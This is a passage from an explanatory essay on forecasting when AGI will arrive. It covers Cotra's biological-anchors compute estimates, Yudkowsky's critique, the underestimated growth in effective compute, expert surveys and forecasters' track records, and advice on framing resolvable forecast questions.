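She gives AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2031 if h is 10%, 2034 if it is 50%, and 2045 if it is 90%. The table assumes that AGI follows the discovery at once, so these dates are too early if it would take years to build. Still, a forecaster can be 90% sure that something essential is missing and also give AGI an even chance of arriving within twenty years.

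### Pricing unknown biology in computation

Another approach is to ask how much computing power would make up for what we don't know about biology. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2020 report on "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it.

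Nobody knew the answer to the first part, so Cotra used several "biological anchors", which are estimates of how much computation it took to produce a human mind. Epoch AI summarises them in a guide to the report. The figures are median numbers of arithmetic operations. For comparison, training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

| Anchor | Operations | Weight |
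|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
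| More than any of these | – | 10% |

"Feedback" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. You can see at once whether a sentence makes sense, but it may take years to find out whether a business plan was any good.

The evolution anchor is the most relevant to a hidden requirement. Cotra assumed that neurons had existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any time, and that a typical one was as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations a second. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹. An engineer who could repeat evolution's whole search wouldn't need to know what the hidden requirement was. (A later essay by Alexander gives the figure as 10⁴⁵, which is ten thousand times too high.)

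This works only if a computer can supply the requirement. The calculation counts what neurons do as arithmetic. If Penrose is right that brains use physics no program can reproduce, 10⁴¹ operations won't be enough, and neither will any larger number. Cotra's final 10% doesn't cover this, because it is for the possibility that AI needs more computation than any of the anchors. Repeating evolution would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, which might take much less computation than simulating their nervous systems, or much more.

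A forecaster can deal with the first problem by using the formula again. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the requirement isn't computable should multiply each figure by 0.9, which lowers the 2100 figure to about 70%.

If the requirement is computable but expensive, the anchors turn it into a delay. Suppose a critic like Chirimuuta is right that the chemistry of brain cells matters, and that including it multiplies the necessary computation by *k*. If the computation available, adjusted for better methods, grows by a factor of *g* each year, the delay is:

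log k / log g years

If the chemistry makes the job a million times harder and *g* is 3.6, the delay is about eleven years. If *g* is 10.7, it is about six. Growth that fast can't last forever, so the formula gets less reliable as *k* gets larger. But the formula shows that the brain could be far more complicated than people think and AGI could still arrive only slightly later.

### Yudkowsky's objection

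Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks such estimates are worthless. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary debate with the people who have made them, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, but they weren't intelligent.

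Yudkowsky notes that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he thinks they use computation just as differently. We don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will, and "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". The timing of AGI will depend on what researchers have learned, which a graph of computing power doesn't show.

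Yudkowsky also considers a version of the hidden-requirement argument, in which an imaginary opponent asks how he can be sure that general intelligence doesn't require simulating a brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter. He answers that this might be necessary to copy a particular person, but that it is very unlikely that all of that chemical activity contributes to intelligence and that no simpler design would work. That seems right, though it is a judgement about probability and doesn't rule the possibility out.

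The objection is strong against using an anchor as a best guess, but weaker against using one as an upper limit. If a method that needs a huge amount of computation would work, then the most efficient method can't need more, however differently it uses computation. Holden Karnofsky defended the report this way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that nobody is likely to build AI by the brute-force training it describes, and that some tasks might be impossible to learn by trial and error. But he thought that by 2060 there would be enough computing power for almost any training run one could imagine needing, and he put the chance of transformative AI by then at 50%.

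Yudkowsky expected the anchors to be too high, because researchers would find methods that need less compute. So his objection doesn't support the view that a missing requirement will make AGI take longer than Cotra estimated.

### The growth rate that was wrong

By 2026 Cotra's date looked too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that the error came mostly from her estimate of how fast methods would improve. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used measurements from Epoch AI to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model.

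The important quantity is "effective compute", the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. The original forecasts implied that it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Over five years, the first rate gives a 600-fold increase and the second a 140,000-fold one. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But they expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200% a year.

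Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of how much less computation newer programs needed to match a 2012 image classifier. That was an easy task by 2020, and methods improve more slowly on easy tasks than on hard ones. She had warned that this was the part she had researched least, and when she released the *Draft report on AI timelines* she said its numbers were still "very much in flux". Her estimate that machines were a few hundred times less efficient than brains had a similar weakness. It relied partly on comparing kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels, and a commenter quoted in *Open Thread 422* points out that those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

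Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 for AGI when Crox put in the measured growth rates. That forecast applies only if no requirement is missing, so it belongs in the first half of the formula. Correcting the growth rate doesn't reduce h. A forecaster who takes 2030 as her overall estimate has in effect set h to zero.

### What experts think, and how forecasters have done

The most quoted survey on whether current approaches to AI are missing something comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers worked on the society's report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and also collected views from the wider community. Of the 475 people who answered the survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce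 AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that more than 60% thought human-like reasoning would depend largely on symbolic methods, a view Marcus shares. Van der Weij notes that about 67% of respondents worked at universities and 19% at companies.

The 76% is the share of people who thought success unlikely. It doesn't measure how unlikely they thought it was, so it would be a mistake to use it as h. If those people put the chance of a missing piece at 80% on average, and everyone else put it at 20%, the average for the whole group would be 66%. Using 66% as h, with the chances of 80% and 30% from the first example, gives a 47% chance of AGI by 2035.

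The respondents also weren't asked when AGI would arrive. Someone can think that scaling alone will fail and still expect the missing idea within five years. The respondents answered before the models of 2026 existed, so their views may have changed since.

Surveys that do ask for dates can be off by decades. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its models' solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

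Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites this survey as one example in a review of eighteen months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and you would have done well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

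Todd also checks his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, by the end of 2026, but it scored 53% by the end of 2025. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by December 2027. One reason he gives for underestimating progress is that it had sped up in 2024, and he and others half expected it to slow down again.

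Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found that the median forecasts for several tests were close. Forecasters expected 40% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

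These records are a good reason to forecast somewhat faster progress on tests of software. They are weaker evidence about robots, and very weak evidence about a requirement that matters only at the last step before AGI. A forecaster who has already lowered h because of AI's success in mathematics would count the same evidence twice if she lowered it again because experts failed to predict that success. She can reasonably use their mistake to raise her estimate of how fast progress goes if nothing is missing, which is a different number in the formula.

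### Choosing a question that has an answer

A forecast about AGI can fail because people disagree about whether it came true. If two people had bet in 2025 on whether AGI would arrive by the end of 2026, Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus would name different winners. A forecaster could correctly predict everything machines would be able to do and still not know whether she had won the bet.

It is better to forecast something people can observe, and to say in advance who will judge it and how. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to its model. Critics say that AI lacks the capacity to learn on the job, and this forecast turns that capacity into something a company could measure. It still needs a few details, such as which tasks count and whether the agent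 may keep written notes. But people could agree on whether the agent's failure rate had halved even if they disagreed about whether it was "truly" learning.

Several questions test a forecaster's judgment better than one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) picks two tasks in each of five areas, including video, game design and mathematics. It gives AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. One of the easier tasks is playing Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training. If the probabilities are good, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Success on all five harder tasks would suggest that the forecaster had underestimated AI, which nobody could conclude from a single result.

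A forecaster who suspects a missing requirement learns most from questions where it would greatly change the odds. Suppose she is asked whether, by the end of 2030, a robot will clear the table and wash up in ten homes its developers have never seen, with nobody controlling it remotely. She might give this a 70% chance if robots need only more data and better hands, and a 15% chance if they lack something more basic. With h at 50%, her forecast is about 43%. For a question about next year's mathematics scores, she might give 95% and 90%, so she would learn almost nothing about h from the answer.

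Questions like these are also closer to what people need to know. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to train has to estimate how well machines will read scans in ten years, how often a doctor will have to check the results, and what the law will allow. It can do this without deciding whether the machines are generally intelligent.
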